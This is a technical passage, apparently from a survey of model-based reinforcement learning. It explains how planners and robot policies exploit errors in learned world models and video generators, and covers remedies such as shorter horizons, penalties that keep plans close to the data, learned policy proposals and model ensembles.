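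To measure exploitation, they compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it received. They also ran the same planner on the simulator itself, which amounts to a perfect model. The planner rarely overestimated its reward with the simulator but often did with learned models, especially on tasks where moving bodies touch, such as catching a ball in a cup or spinning an object with a finger. Because only the model differed, this comparison rules out the planner's own workings as the source of the overestimates.

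On four of the five tasks, the planner earned only slightly less reward than it did with the perfect model, and the most common difference between expected and received reward was about zero. On the fifth, in which a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the planner overestimated the reward at nearly every step and found actions that made the humanoid float in mid-air. The model's predictions for this task were wrong even for action sequences that no planner had chosen. The ball and cup task is more instructive because its model would have passed most ordinary tests.

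### Robot policies trained inside generated video

These older experiments used small models of simulated worlds. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained policies for robot arms inside large video generators. The policies are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They usually learn by imitating human demonstrations, which limits their performance. Reinforcement learning could improve them further, but it needs far more trials than a real robot can conveniently perform. So the groups trained video models to generate what the cameras would see after each movement, and ran the trials inside those models.

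A generated video contains no score, so a separate network, the *reward model*, judges from the frames whether the task has succeeded. Suppose the robot has to pick up a mug, and the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of it. In reality the mug stays on the table, but the video model may generate a frame with the mug in the gripper, perhaps because closed grippers in its training videos usually hold something. The reward model correctly recognises a mug in a gripper and reports success, so the policy is rewarded for an action that would miss the mug. Training the reward model on more real images would not fix this, because the error is in the generated frame, which the reward model judged correctly. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, use the term *hallucinations* for such systematic mismatches between imagined and real outcomes. They show an example in which the model imagines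 that a grasp succeeds when the same grasp fails in reality.

If video models erred towards failure as often as towards success, they would be less dangerous to train in. *DreamTrue* (2026) provides evidence that they lean towards success. Its experiment took action sequences from four policies on three two-handed tasks, generated a video for each, had people judge whether the video showed success, and compared their verdicts with what happened in a physics simulator. For the ordinary video models, the line that best fitted the results was

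predicted success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087.

In the video models, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time, while one that really succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed about 91% of the time. The excess came from grasps that failed in reality but succeeded in the generated videos. People judged the videos, so a faulty reward model cannot explain the result. Nobody had trained the policies to do well inside the video models either, so the overestimation existed before any search could exploit it. *DreamTrue*'s own model, trained further to follow the robot's actions faithfully, reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and had almost no overall bias.

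*PlayWorld* (2026) ran a similar check, comparing predicted success rates with 20 real trials per policy. It found a correlation of 0.88 for its own model and large discrepancies for other models. A high correlation suggests that a model can rank policies, but the model could still overestimate success in general. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) offers less formal evidence. It gave its video model action sequences that should fail, and most of the resulting videos showed failures. This may not be accurate enough for training, because a policy can learn to repeat the actions that the model wrongly shows succeeding.

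### How one false success changes a policy

The usual training algorithm in this work, called GRPO, makes such exceptions count heavily. It generates a group of rollouts from the same starting point and compares each one's reward with the group average. The weight of a rollout in the next update is

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a hard grasp, and all eight would miss in reality. If the video model shows eight failures, all the rewards are equal and the policy does not change. If it shows one false success with a reward of 1, that rollout gets a weight of about +2.5 and each of the others about −0.35. The entire update then comes from this error, and it trains the policy to repeat the miss that the video model showed as a success. False successes therefore do the most harm on tasks where real success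 is rare, which is also where *DreamTrue* found them to be most common.

According to Jiang and colleagues, video models hallucinate during policy training because errors compound over a rollout and because the improving policy drifts away from the model's training data. They addressed the first problem by starting some rollouts from recorded moments near the critical part of a task, so the model generates less video before the grasp. They addressed the second by letting the partly trained policy act in the real environment, then retraining the video model on the data this produced.

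Jiang and colleagues tested their method on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with the physics simulator standing in for reality. Starting from policies trained on one demonstration per task, the method raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, a 2025 method that also trains inside a video model but has no comparable safeguards, reached 50.9%. Reinforcement learning directly in the simulator, with the same limit of 2,500 trajectories for each group of ten tasks, reached 44.6%. On the longest tasks, WMPO brought no improvement (13.8% before and after), while Jiang and colleagues' method reached 35.8%.

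Errors that build up over a rollout would explain the failure on long tasks. But WMPO also used a different, less accurate video model, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the safeguards. Hallucinations also do not always ruin a policy. Even without safeguards, training in the video model raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points, more than training directly on the same amount of real experience did.

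*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, addresses another source of hallucinations. Reinforcement learning needs some randomness in the robot's movements so that it can compare different actions, but the researchers observe that the video model's predictions get worse if this randomness makes the arm jitter. They therefore vary whole stretches of movement together, which keeps the motion smooth. They also divide long tasks into stages and train the policy on each stage in short rollouts that begin from recorded states. On a real robot that packs a phone in four stages, the success rate rose from 30% to 75%. The result shows that a policy can learn a long task this way and transfer it to a real robot, but not which of the changes mattered most.

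### Lowering the reward for doubtful video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the video model alone and adjust the reward. They trained an additional network to estimate, for every eight generated frames, how far the video has departed from what would really happen. Its output is a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and the policy receives

adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × reward,

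where α sets the strength of the penalty. To train the network, they generated video for recorded actions and measured how far it differed from the recorded video in content, depth and motion, along with its image quality.

Image quality was a poor guide to whether a clip was hallucinated. In one test, people had marked 18 of 50 short clips as hallucinated. When one of these was paired at random with an accurate clip, the new network gave the hallucinated clip the higher score 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The hallucinated clips tended to look better than the accurate ones, so a person who checks whether the videos look sharp would learn little about whether a policy can rely on them.

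On three groups of LIBERO tasks, the new method's average success rate after training was 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of Jiang and colleagues' method without the retraining step, and 48.7% before reinforcement learning. On a real robot, the new method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for the earlier method and 27 for the original policy. With so few trials, these differences could be due to chance.

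Chen and colleagues also trained policies with and without the hallucination score and tested them at three points during training. Of the experiments in these papers, this one comes closest to showing what happens as the search continues. The table gives real success rates in percent, with α = 0.3.

| Task group | Hallucination score | 80 updates | 120 updates | 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
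| Spatial | not used | 61.6 | 64.6 | 69.2 |
| Spatial | used | 73.2 | 74.4 | 77.2 |
| Object | not used | 50.4 | 54.2 | 49.6 |
| Object | used | 52.8 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| Goal | not used | 60.4 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| Goal | used | 60.2 | 60.6 | 61.6 |

If policies were increasingly exploiting the video model, real success without the score should rise and then fall. It did so only in the Object group, where it fell by less than five points. In the other two groups, it was still rising when training ended after 200 updates. The experiment therefore gives at most a hint of the pattern that Kurutach and colleagues saw on the swimmer, though longer training might make the pattern clearer.

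The score helped a lot in the Spatial group, made little difference in the Object group and hurt slightly in the Goal group. Chen and colleagues attribute the Goal result to a penalty that was too weak, since setting α = 1 raised the figure to 66.2%. They may be right, but then the best strength depends on the task, and researchers have to find it by testing policies outside the model, as Ha and Schmidhuber did to choose their temperature.

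The formula for the weights also suggests that the penalty has no effect when a group contains only one apparent success. Multiplying that success's reward by 0.7 also multiplies the group's standard deviation by 0.7, so the two effects cancel and a false success keeps its weight of +2.5. The penalty matters when the group also contains a success that the score rates as genuine. In a group of eight rollouts with one of each, the largest possible penalty at α = 0.3 changes their weights from about 1.6 each to about 2.0 for the genuine success and 1.2 for the false one. The method can therefore steer a policy towards its more believable successes, but it offers little protection on tasks so hard that every success is false.

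### A small gap, and what it can hide

*Dream-MPC* concludes that its policy may not be exploiting its model on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright using a motor at the middle joint. The differences between the return the method predicted and the return it earned were small, over ten episodes for each of three training runs.

They suggest two reasons. The model only had to predict 15 steps ahead, which gives errors little time to build up, and the planner planned again from the real state after each action. The search was also very small. It considered five action sequences, all proposed by a trained policy, and improved each once, which left few opportunities to find an overrated plan. The researchers warn that models for other tasks may be less accurate.

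They measured predicted return minus true return for the behaviour the planner chose, which is the standard test for model exploitation. This gap is easy to compute because it requires only the planner's forecast and a few real episodes. A large positive gap is a warning, but the comparison of planners in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* showed that it can have causes other than the search. A small gap is also hard to interpret.

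The main reason follows from the bound on regret derived earlier. A planner that chooses plan p̂ over the best plan p\* loses at most e(p̂) − e(p\*), where e is the model's error for each plan. The gap measures only e(p̂). Suppose the coffee robot's model correctly predicts a return of 10 for the crossing it chooses, but predicts 9 for another crossing that would earn 14. The gap is zero, but the robot loses 4 points on every trip. The model is exploitable by Bhamidipaty and colleagues' definition because it ranks the two crossings in the wrong order.

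A small gap between predicted and actual return is not evidence that a model ranks plans well, because the gap is also small when both returns are low. The Acrobot result could be such a case. Working from camera images, the version of the method that the researchers checked averaged a return of only 147 on the task, while other methods in the same paper reached about 290.

*Dream-MPC* contains a clearer example from a task in which a simulated dog has to run. One system in the comparison had learned without a planner and performed poorly, but its estimates of future return were fairly accurate for its own behaviour. When the researchers used the same system to estimate returns for a much better policy, the estimates were far too low and nearly the same for every episode, presumably because its training had never included good running. Testing the estimates only on the system's own behaviour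 would not have revealed this error.

On the same task, a system that did use a planner during training overestimated its returns at first and underestimated them by the end. A single measurement could have shown either error, depending on when it was taken. Averaging over episodes can also mislead, because overestimates in some episodes cancel underestimates in others.

The gap is also a flawed way to judge remedies, because anything that lowers predicted returns will shrink it, whether or not the planner chooses better. In the Doom experiment, the gap was negative at a temperature of 1.15 because the controller survived 174 steps longer in the real game than in the model. More importantly, real survival had risen from about 200 steps to more than 1,000. At 1.30 the gap was only −21, but the controller was a third worse than at 1.15.

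## Limiting how far and how freely the planner searches

Some remedies limit the planner's search so that it is less likely to exploit the model's errors, without correcting the errors themselves. The planner may look fewer steps ahead, or consider only plans that resemble the training data.

### How small errors grow over a rollout

Ke, Singh and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning Dynamics Model in Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating the Long Term Future* that one-step accuracy poorly predicts how well a planner will do, because small errors build up over a rollout (*compounding error*).

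Suppose that for every state and action, the model's next-state probabilities are within δ of the true ones in *total variation distance*, which is the largest gap between the predicted and true probability of any event, such as a spill. With δ = 0.01, an imagined crossing of the kitchen can match a real one with at least 99% probability at each step. The chance that the two have diverged after t steps is then at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ, which is 1% after one step, about 10% after ten and 63% after a hundred.

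If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step after the crossings have parted adds at most 1 to the error in the return. Adding up these errors, with later ones discounted, gives the *simulation lemma*, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 1998. It states that the predicted and true returns of any policy differ by at most an amount that depends on the one-step error and the effective horizon. Writing h for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ):

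|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ Σ γᵗ[1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

When the error is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the limit grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Older versions of the lemma are looser. For example, Janner and colleagues bound the chance of divergence by tδ, which removes the denominator. Lobel and Parr proved in 2024 that the form above is the tightest possible.

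### A safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the lemma into a limit on how far a planner may look ahead. Its main theorem showed that almost any wrong model reverses the order of some policies, but many of those reversals may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also defines a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if the model prefers one policy by more than ε while the other is really better by more than ε. If the model's error is at most ε for every policy, no such reversal can exist, because it would take errors adding up to more than 2ε. Setting the limit in the simulation lemma equal to ε and solving for h gives the *safe horizon*:

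H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. Reducing the model error δ by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, therefore increases the permitted effective horizon by a factor of about nine, from 11 to 101.

The required accuracy rises so steeply partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the highest possible return rises from 11 to 101. If the designers tolerate reversals of up to 10% of the highest possible return, the same formula gives horizons of about 12 and 1,112. The safe horizon then grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy.

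A small example shows why the limit cannot be improved. Suppose the coffee robot earns 1 point for every step on which it still holds the cup, and it can hold the cup by the handle or by the rim. The handle never slips, but the rim has a 1% chance of slipping on each step, and a dropped cup is lost for good. The model swaps these two probabilities, so its one-step error is 0.01. With an effective horizon of 11, the handle is worth 11 points and the rim 10, so a robot that trusts the model chooses the rim and loses 1 point. With a horizon of 101, the handle is worth 101 points and the rim 50.5, so the robot loses half its return from the same error.

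The formula is hard to apply to a real robot. It uses the model's worst error over all states and actions, and a fixed dataset can't be used to measure how wrong a neural network is far from the data. If the error is close to 1 anywhere, the safe horizon with a tolerance of 1 is only about two steps. Total variation distance also treats a near miss like a complete miss. If the model predicts one exact position for the cup and the cup ends up a millimetre away, the distance is 1. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding how the permitted horizon depends on accuracy than for choosing a number of steps.

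It also leaves out what an effective horizon of 11 costs if the task rewards something that takes 100 steps.

### Less data, shorter horizon

Nan Jiang and colleagues had already put the benefit and the cost of a short horizon into one formula in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). The task has an effective horizon h, but the planner uses a shorter one, g. In the form that Arumugam and colleagues give, the planner's loss compared with the best policy is, with high probability, at most

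R(h − g) + 2Rg² √(log(2SAP/q) / 2n).

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of times the data contain each action in each state, and q is the probability that the guarantee fails. P is the number of policies that are best at the planner's horizon under at least one possible set of dynamics.

The term R(h − g) is the loss from ignoring later rewards. The rest of the loss comes from errors in the model, and it shrinks with more data but grows with the square of the planner's horizon. P, the number of policies the planner may have to choose among, also grows with the horizon and can reach Aˢ (A to the power of S). If the planner considers only the next reward, the same policy is best whatever the dynamics are, so errors in the modeled dynamics don't affect its choice. Shortening the horizon therefore works much like reducing the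 set of policies.

Arumugam and colleagues repeated the 2015 experiment on randomly generated tasks with ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. They fitted models to between 5 and 50 short trajectories of random behaviour, then planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. Intermediate values lost the least true return, and the best value rose with more data. The formula was a much cruder guide on these tasks. Following it would mean ignoring the future completely with fewer than 50,000 samples of each transition, and using the full horizon with more than 900,000.

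Arumugam and colleagues tried two other restraints. One was to plan as if the robot would sometimes take a random action instead of the chosen one. A plan that exploits an error in the model often needs a precise series of actions, so it loses much of its predicted return if any of them may go wrong. The results were almost a mirror image of those for the discount factor, with a moderate amount of randomness working best and less needed as data increased. They suspect that random actions shorten the horizon indirectly, by making distant states harder to predict.

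Another way to restrain the planner is to use a smaller policy network. In one experiment on Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a falling spacecraft has to touch down gently, policies were trained inside a learned model with 1 to 2,000 units in their single hidden layer. Larger policies kept earning higher returns in the model, but returns in the real task fell once the layer had more than about 250 units. The results are averaged over 40 runs, and only the policy's size changed, so this is one of the cleaner demonstrations that giving the planner more freedom can reduce the true return.

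### Short rollouts from real states

A lower discount factor makes the planner shortsighted. Janner and colleagues avoided this in their 2019 method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), by separating how long the model runs from how far ahead rewards count. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Fit the model, a group of seven networks, to all real transitions so far.
2. Take one real step with the current policy and record it.
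3. Pick recorded states at random, typically 400 of them. From each, run the model for k steps under the current policy and store the predicted transitions.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the predicted transitions, then go back to step 2. Refit the model at regular intervals.

The rollouts in step 3 are called *branched rollouts* because they branch off from states that really occurred. They can stop after k steps because the learning algorithm also trains a value function, which estimates the return from any state onwards and so accounts for the rewards after step k. Even one-step rollouts add information, because the recorded data include the outcome of only one action in each state, and the model can predict what other actions might have done. But the value function can also be wrong, which is why short rollouts can do harm in offline learning.

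Janner and colleagues also analysed how long the rollouts should be. Write c for how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and m for the model's one-step error in the states that the new policy visits. Their bound on how far the true return can fall short of the return estimated from branched rollouts then simplifies to

2R(cγᵏh² + mkh).

Longer rollouts reduce the part of the bound that contains c, because they depend less on the old policy's choice of states, but increase the part that contains m, because the model can err at more steps. Extending the rollouts from k to k + 1 steps lowers the total only if m is smaller than cγᵏ. At k = 0 this condition is m < c, so using the model at all is worthwhile only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy.

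In the worst case, the model's error in new states grows so quickly as the policy changes that the best rollout length is zero. Janner and colleagues therefore relied on their measurements, in which the error grew more slowly, which can justify using rollouts.

"When to Trust Your Model" (Janner et al., 2019) compares rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best schedule started with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Using one-step rollouts throughout preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, although the researchers judged the model accurate enough for that length. With 500-step rollouts, the policy could not learn effectively. The schedules for other tasks never exceeded 25 steps, although an episode lasts 1,000.

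These comparisons measure true return, which makes them better evidence than the paper's direct check for exploitation. In that check, a trained Hopper policy's returns in the model closely followed its real returns, and on other tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. As the Acrobot case showed, choices can be bad even when predicted returns are close to or below real ones. But the comparisons don't prove that the long rollouts failed because of exploitation. After 500 steps, the model's predictions may be too inaccurate for the policy to learn from.

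### Gradients, samples and trees

How a planner searches could matter as much as how far it searches. A planner that samples purely at random finds an overrated plan only if it draws that plan. Many planners, such as those using the *cross-entropy method*, sample again around the highest-scoring candidates, so a sample near an overrated plan can lead them to it.

A gradient-based planner calculates how the predicted return would change with each action, then adjusts all the actions together in the direction that raises it fastest. Researchers use nearly the same procedure to construct *adversarial examples*, images with changes that are too small to notice but make a classifier give a wrong answer. In both cases, an optimizer adjusts the input to a fixed network to raise a chosen output. A plan of 20 actions for a robot with eight motors contains 160 numbers. Random samples cover such a space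 very thinly, but a gradient-based planner can find a small coordinated change to all 160 numbers that raises the predicted return, perhaps without improving the actual return.

Gradient-based planners should therefore exploit model errors more, but there is little evidence that they do. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* found almost the same overestimate for both kinds of planner. *Dream-MPC*, which uses gradients, achieved an average score 20.5% higher than a sampling planner using the same learned models on 24 simulated tasks. It searched only three steps ahead and evaluated the model 15 times per action, compared with 9,216 times for the sampling planner. More gradient steps or a longer horizon lowered the return on some tasks, possibly because of model errors. On this evidence, the amount of optimization and its starting point matter at least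 as much as whether the planner uses gradients.

Tree search suits problems with a limited number of actions at each step, such as board games. The planner extends promising branches and rates each action by the average result of all the rollouts that passed through it. One overrated outcome therefore affects the rating less than it would if the planner used the highest prediction. This protection is limited because the planner runs more rollouts through branches that look good, so the errors in those branches make up more of the average.

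### Keeping plans close to the data

A more direct restraint is to subtract points from plans that look unlike the training data. Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, have the planner maximise

Σ [r(s, a) − αE(s, a, s′)],

where s′ is the state that the model predicts will follow. E is the *energy* of the transition, a number that is low for transitions like those in the data and high for unusual ones. The setting α determines how strongly the planner avoids unusual transitions.

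An earlier version used a *denoising autoencoder*, a network trained to remove noise. The researchers add random noise to recorded transitions and train the network to recover the originals. The best guess at the original lies in the direction where recorded transitions are more common, so the network moves an unusual transition towards them. The penalty is the size of that correction.

The correction can be misleadingly small, though. If the data contain only slow and fast crossings, a medium-speed crossing may be pulled equally toward both and receive almost no correction, even though nothing like it appears in the data. Boney and colleagues therefore train a network that outputs the energy itself and whose slope has to match the correction.

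One experiment compared planning with and without the energy penalty on half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, after five episodes of training. The planner used the cross-entropy method, which searches by sampling. Without the penalty, it found plans whose high predicted rewards did not materialise. The penalty kept predicted rewards close to real ones and improved the real outcome. The experiment covers only one task at one point in training, but it reports both the gap between predicted and real rewards and the real reward itself.

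The gains were smaller with a better model. When Boney and colleagues added the penalties to a group of networks trained for 300 episodes, the average return rose from 10,955 to 12,967 with the denoising penalty and to 13,052 with the energy penalty. The standard deviations are all around 3,000, so the difference between the two penalties is not meaningful. Neither penalty helped on three tasks where the robot has few motors. That fits the idea that a planner needs many adjustable numbers to exploit a model, though those tasks may also have been too easy to leave room for improvement.

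Ke and colleagues make unusual plans harder to express rather than penalising them. Their model generates both observations and actions from *latent variables*, hidden numbers that summarise what happens over a stretch of time. The planner searches over these variables, and the model translates them into actions. Because the model learned this translation from recorded behaviour, its actions tend to resemble that behaviour. A coffee robot trained on careful crossings would have latent values for going left or right around the chair, but perhaps none for sprinting.

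Ke and colleagues write that searching over latent variables ensures the plan stays where the model is valid. That seems too strong, because an optimizer could still choose extreme values of those variables, or combinations that never occurred in training. Their method earned more reward than earlier ones on a wheeled robot task and a puzzle with a locked door, but it also trains the model to predict further into the future. We therefore can't tell from those comparisons how much of the improvement came from the better model and how much from the restrained search.

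### Letting a learned policy propose plans

MuZero, a DeepMind system that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, restrains its tree search with a learned policy. Its model does not predict the next screen or board position. It predicts rewards, values and the policy's own choices, which are what the search needs. At each point in the tree, the search picks the action with the highest

Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

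Q(a) is the average predicted value of the action so far, π(a) is the probability that the policy gives it, N(a) is how many times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries at that point. The factor c is about 1.25.

Suppose the search has made 50 tries. An untried action that the policy gives a 1% chance gets a bonus of 0.09, while an action with a 50% chance that the search has already tried 25 times gets 0.17. The search therefore tends to return to the familiar action and may never evaluate the unfamiliar one, however much the model overrates it. MuZero then chooses its move according to how often the search tried each action, so it is unlikely to play a move with a high predicted value but few tries.

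He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 20 to 30 copies of MuZero on each of three tasks and compared the returns that the models predicted for various policies with the true returns. The models were less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that had collected the data, which limited how much planning could improve on existing behaviour. MuZero's learned policy reduced this problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model was more accurate. The policy therefore acts as a rough substitute for an estimate of the model's uncertainty, although it was not trained for that purpose.

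On many tasks, limiting the depth of a planner's search reduces performance only slightly. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested MuZero on eight tasks with parts of its search removed. A version that never searched more than one step ahead reached a median of 47% of the full system's performance, but searching two steps ahead during training worked surprisingly well, even in Go on a small board.

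Longer searches can still help considerably. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the original MuZero paper, reports that a trained network played Go much better when it searched longer, even though training had run the model for only five steps at a time. Hamrick and colleagues note that this seems to contradict findings such as Janner's, where long rollouts did harm. One possible reason is that MuZero's search follows its learned policy closely, so extra search mostly examines plausible moves more closely. MuZero also keeps training on the games it plays, which gives it a chance to correct its overestimates of moves.

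Running the same search in both a learned model and a perfect one helps show what a learned policy contributes. Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2022) did this with simulated robots in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*. The planner started from either random actions or the proposals of a policy trained to imitate a successful robot. The table gives the true returns for a four-legged robot called Ant, for which near-optimal behaviour earns about 1,580.

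| Task | Starting actions | Planning with the true simulator | Planning with the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk forward | random | 780 | 280 |
| Walk forward | proposed by a policy | 1,291 | 1,222 |
| Walk backward | random | 771 | 108 |
| Walk backward | proposed by a policy | 1,218 | 1,097 |

When the search started from random actions, using the learned model instead of the simulator lowered the score by 500 points on the forward task and 663 on the backward task. When the policy proposed the starting actions, the drops were only 69 and 121 points. The model and the policy had both learned from a successful robot's data, so the proposals started the search where the model was accurate.

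But the proposals also helped a planner that used the true simulator, which has no errors to exploit, because they made good plans easier to find. When the researchers removed the proposals, the planner with the learned model lost 942 points on the forward task, while the planner with the simulator lost 511. A rough estimate is that about half of the learned-model planner's loss came from the model's errors and half from a harder search.

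On a small humanoid robot with 20 joints, the share that came from the search was much larger. Starting from random actions, the planner achieved a return of only 13 on the forward task even with the true simulator, whereas near-optimal behaviour achieves about 480. The same problem affects the most striking result in *Dream-MPC*. Replacing its policy's proposals with random ones reduced the return on a humanoid running task from 531 to 7, even though the planner considered 512 candidates instead of five and improved each one five times. The paper attributes the collapse to the poor starting point. Without a test in the true simulator, nobody can tell whether exploitation also contributed, so the result is not good evidence that the proposals protect against it.

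### What a restrained planner misses

Suppose the coffee robot's best familiar crossing earns 10 points, an unfamiliar route behind the counter would earn 14, and the model predicts both correctly. If the planner subtracts 5 points from the new route because it looks unlike the data, the robot keeps to the old one and earns 4 points less than it could on every trip. The penalty depends on how unusual a transition is, so it lowers the unfamiliar route's score by the same amount whether the model's prediction is right or wrong.

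In online learning, the robot also fails to collect the data that would show the route is good. Boney and colleagues' planner got good results on the half-cheetah running task from less than 17 minutes of experience, but less restrained methods overtook it later in training. Boney and colleagues suspect that their planner explored too little. Ke and colleagues compensate by training a separate policy to look for behaviour to which the model assigns low probability. When *Dream-MPC* used its small search during training as well, it performed slightly worse than the sampling planner on tasks with many joints, which the paper also attributes to a lack of exploration.

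A policy learned on a poorly matched task can also hinder a planner. Byravan and colleagues used a policy that had learned to move between many poses to propose actions for walking backward. It rarely proposed anything like walking backward, and the robots, especially the humanoid, learned more slowly and performed worse in the end than they did without it.

Limits on the planner's search should probably loosen as the model improves. The best discount factor in Arumugam and colleagues' experiments rose with the amount of data, and Janner and colleagues' best schedule for Hopper lengthened the rollouts during training. But both groups found the best setting by measuring true returns, which is impossible in offline learning.

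A single setting for the whole task is also crude, because a model may be accurate in the middle of the kitchen and wrong near the stairs. Arumugam and colleagues suggest allowing more complex plans where the model is more accurate. To do that, the planner needs an estimate of how accurate each prediction is likely to be.

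## Using several models instead of one

An *ensemble* gives the planner a rough estimate of where predictions are unreliable. Designers train several networks, the *members*, on the same data from different random starting weights, and use the disagreement between their predictions as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Near the data, the members agree because training fits them all to the recorded outcomes. Far from the data, each member's prediction depends largely on its starting weights, so the members tend to disagree.

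In this example, three models predict the return of two plans for the coffee robot.

| Plan | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar crossing | 10.1 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar sprint | 14 | 5 | 2 | 7.0 | 6 |

The robot sprints and loses 4 points when it plans using only model A. It walks instead if it uses the average of all three models' predictions, because the other two models do not share A's error.

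Averaging weakens the optimizer's curse but does not remove it. If five models have independent errors, their average has √5 times less noise than a single model. In the earlier example with 1,000 crossings, averaging five such models would reduce how often one of the ten overrated sprints wins from 92% to about 43%. With 10,000 crossings, a sprint would still win over 99% of the time. Twenty models would reduce these figures to about 1% and 9%, but only if their errors were independent.

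### Training a policy on a different model at each step

Kurutach and colleagues used an ensemble to address the exploitation they had seen on the swimmer task. Their method, ME-TRPO, works as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment for 3,000 steps (6,000 for the humanoid) and add the transitions to the dataset.
2. Train every model on the data. The models differ only in their initial weights and in the order in which they receive the data.
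3. Generate rollouts, picking one model at random at each step to predict the next state.
4. Update the policy on these rollouts with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.
5. After every five updates, check the policy's predicted return in each model separately. Go back to step 3 as long as the return has improved in at least 70% of the models. After several failed checks, go back to step 1.

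With five models, an update passes the check if the return improves in at least four. Suppose an update improves the return in one model only because of an error in that model, and in each of the other four the return is independently equally likely to rise or fall. The update then passes 31% of the time, whereas it would always pass a check that used only the exploited model.

Kurutach and colleagues compared ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 models with a single model. Performance kept improving as they added models, most noticeably on the half cheetah and the four-legged ant, whose dynamics are harder to learn. The full method matched the performance of leading model-free algorithms with about a hundredth of the data.

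Another of their experiments suggests that better predictions are not the only reason more models help. They kept five models and changed only how step 3 used them. When each rollout followed the mean or median of the five predictions, the policy still overfitted, and on the half cheetah its performance fell late in training. This happened even though the mean's squared error is no larger than the average model's, probably because the mean behaves like a single fixed model, whose errors a policy can learn to exploit. Using one model for a whole rollout also left room for overfitting. Picking a model anew at every step worked most reliably across tasks, probably because a policy that relies on one model's error soon faces another model's prediction.

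### Networks that predict a range of outcomes

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), Chua, Calandra and colleagues applied ensembles to planners that replan at every step. Each network in their method, PETS, predicts a normal distribution over the next state, with a mean and a variance for each variable. The variance captures randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty) but not uncertainty due to limited data (epistemic uncertainty), because far from the training data the predicted variance is as arbitrary as the predicted mean.

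PETS therefore uses five such networks. To make them differ more, it trains each on its own *bootstrap sample*, drawn at random with replacement from the dataset until the sample is as large as the dataset. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the transitions and repeats some of the others.

To rate a sequence of actions, the planner makes 20 copies of the current state and assigns each copy to a network. At every step, it draws each copy's next state from its network's bell curve. The sequence's score is the total reward averaged over the 20 copies. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to search for a high-scoring sequence.

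A copy can keep the same network for the whole rollout or switch networks at each step. Keeping the same network avoids PILCO's mistake of treating a model's error as fresh noise at each step. It also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Differences between copies that share a network are aleatoric, and differences between the networks' averages are epistemic. The choice made little difference to performance in PETS. It may matter more in ME-TRPO, which updates a policy many times against the same models, while PETS runs a short new search at each step.

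PETS needed an eighth as much data on half cheetah as one leading model-free algorithm, and 1/125 as much as another. Chua and colleagues also compared four kinds of model. Ensembles of networks that predict distributions did best on every task except cartpole. Overall, single networks that predict distributions came second, ensembles of networks that predict only one outcome came third, and single networks that predict only one outcome came last. Predicting a distribution therefore seems to have helped at least as much as using several networks.

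This is surprising because simulated tasks like these contain little real randomness. Lutter and colleagues suggest that the extra variance itself makes a model harder to exploit, much as a higher temperature did in the Doom experiment. In their tests, ensembles that predicted single outcomes did as well or better, as long as training penalised errors over several steps instead of one.

### Averaging predictions or penalising disagreement

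PETS averages its networks' predictions but does not lower a plan's score when the networks disagree. If model A in the table predicted 24 for the sprint instead of 14, the average would be 10.3 and the robot would sprint, even though the predictions ranged from 2 to 24. A planner that subtracted the standard deviation of the three predictions, about 9.7, from their average would choose the familiar crossing.

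Averaging the models' predictions works if their errors largely cancel out. Penalizing plans on which the models disagree can work even if the errors don't cancel, but only if the models disagree strongly where their predictions are wrong. Many offline methods subtract disagreement from the reward, while a system that can collect new data may instead seek out situations where the models disagree and learn from them.

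*Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) describes two common ways to measure disagreement between models. One is the largest distance between any two models' mean predictions. The other is the standard deviation of all the models' predicted distributions combined, which mixes disagreement between the models with the randomness that each model predicts.

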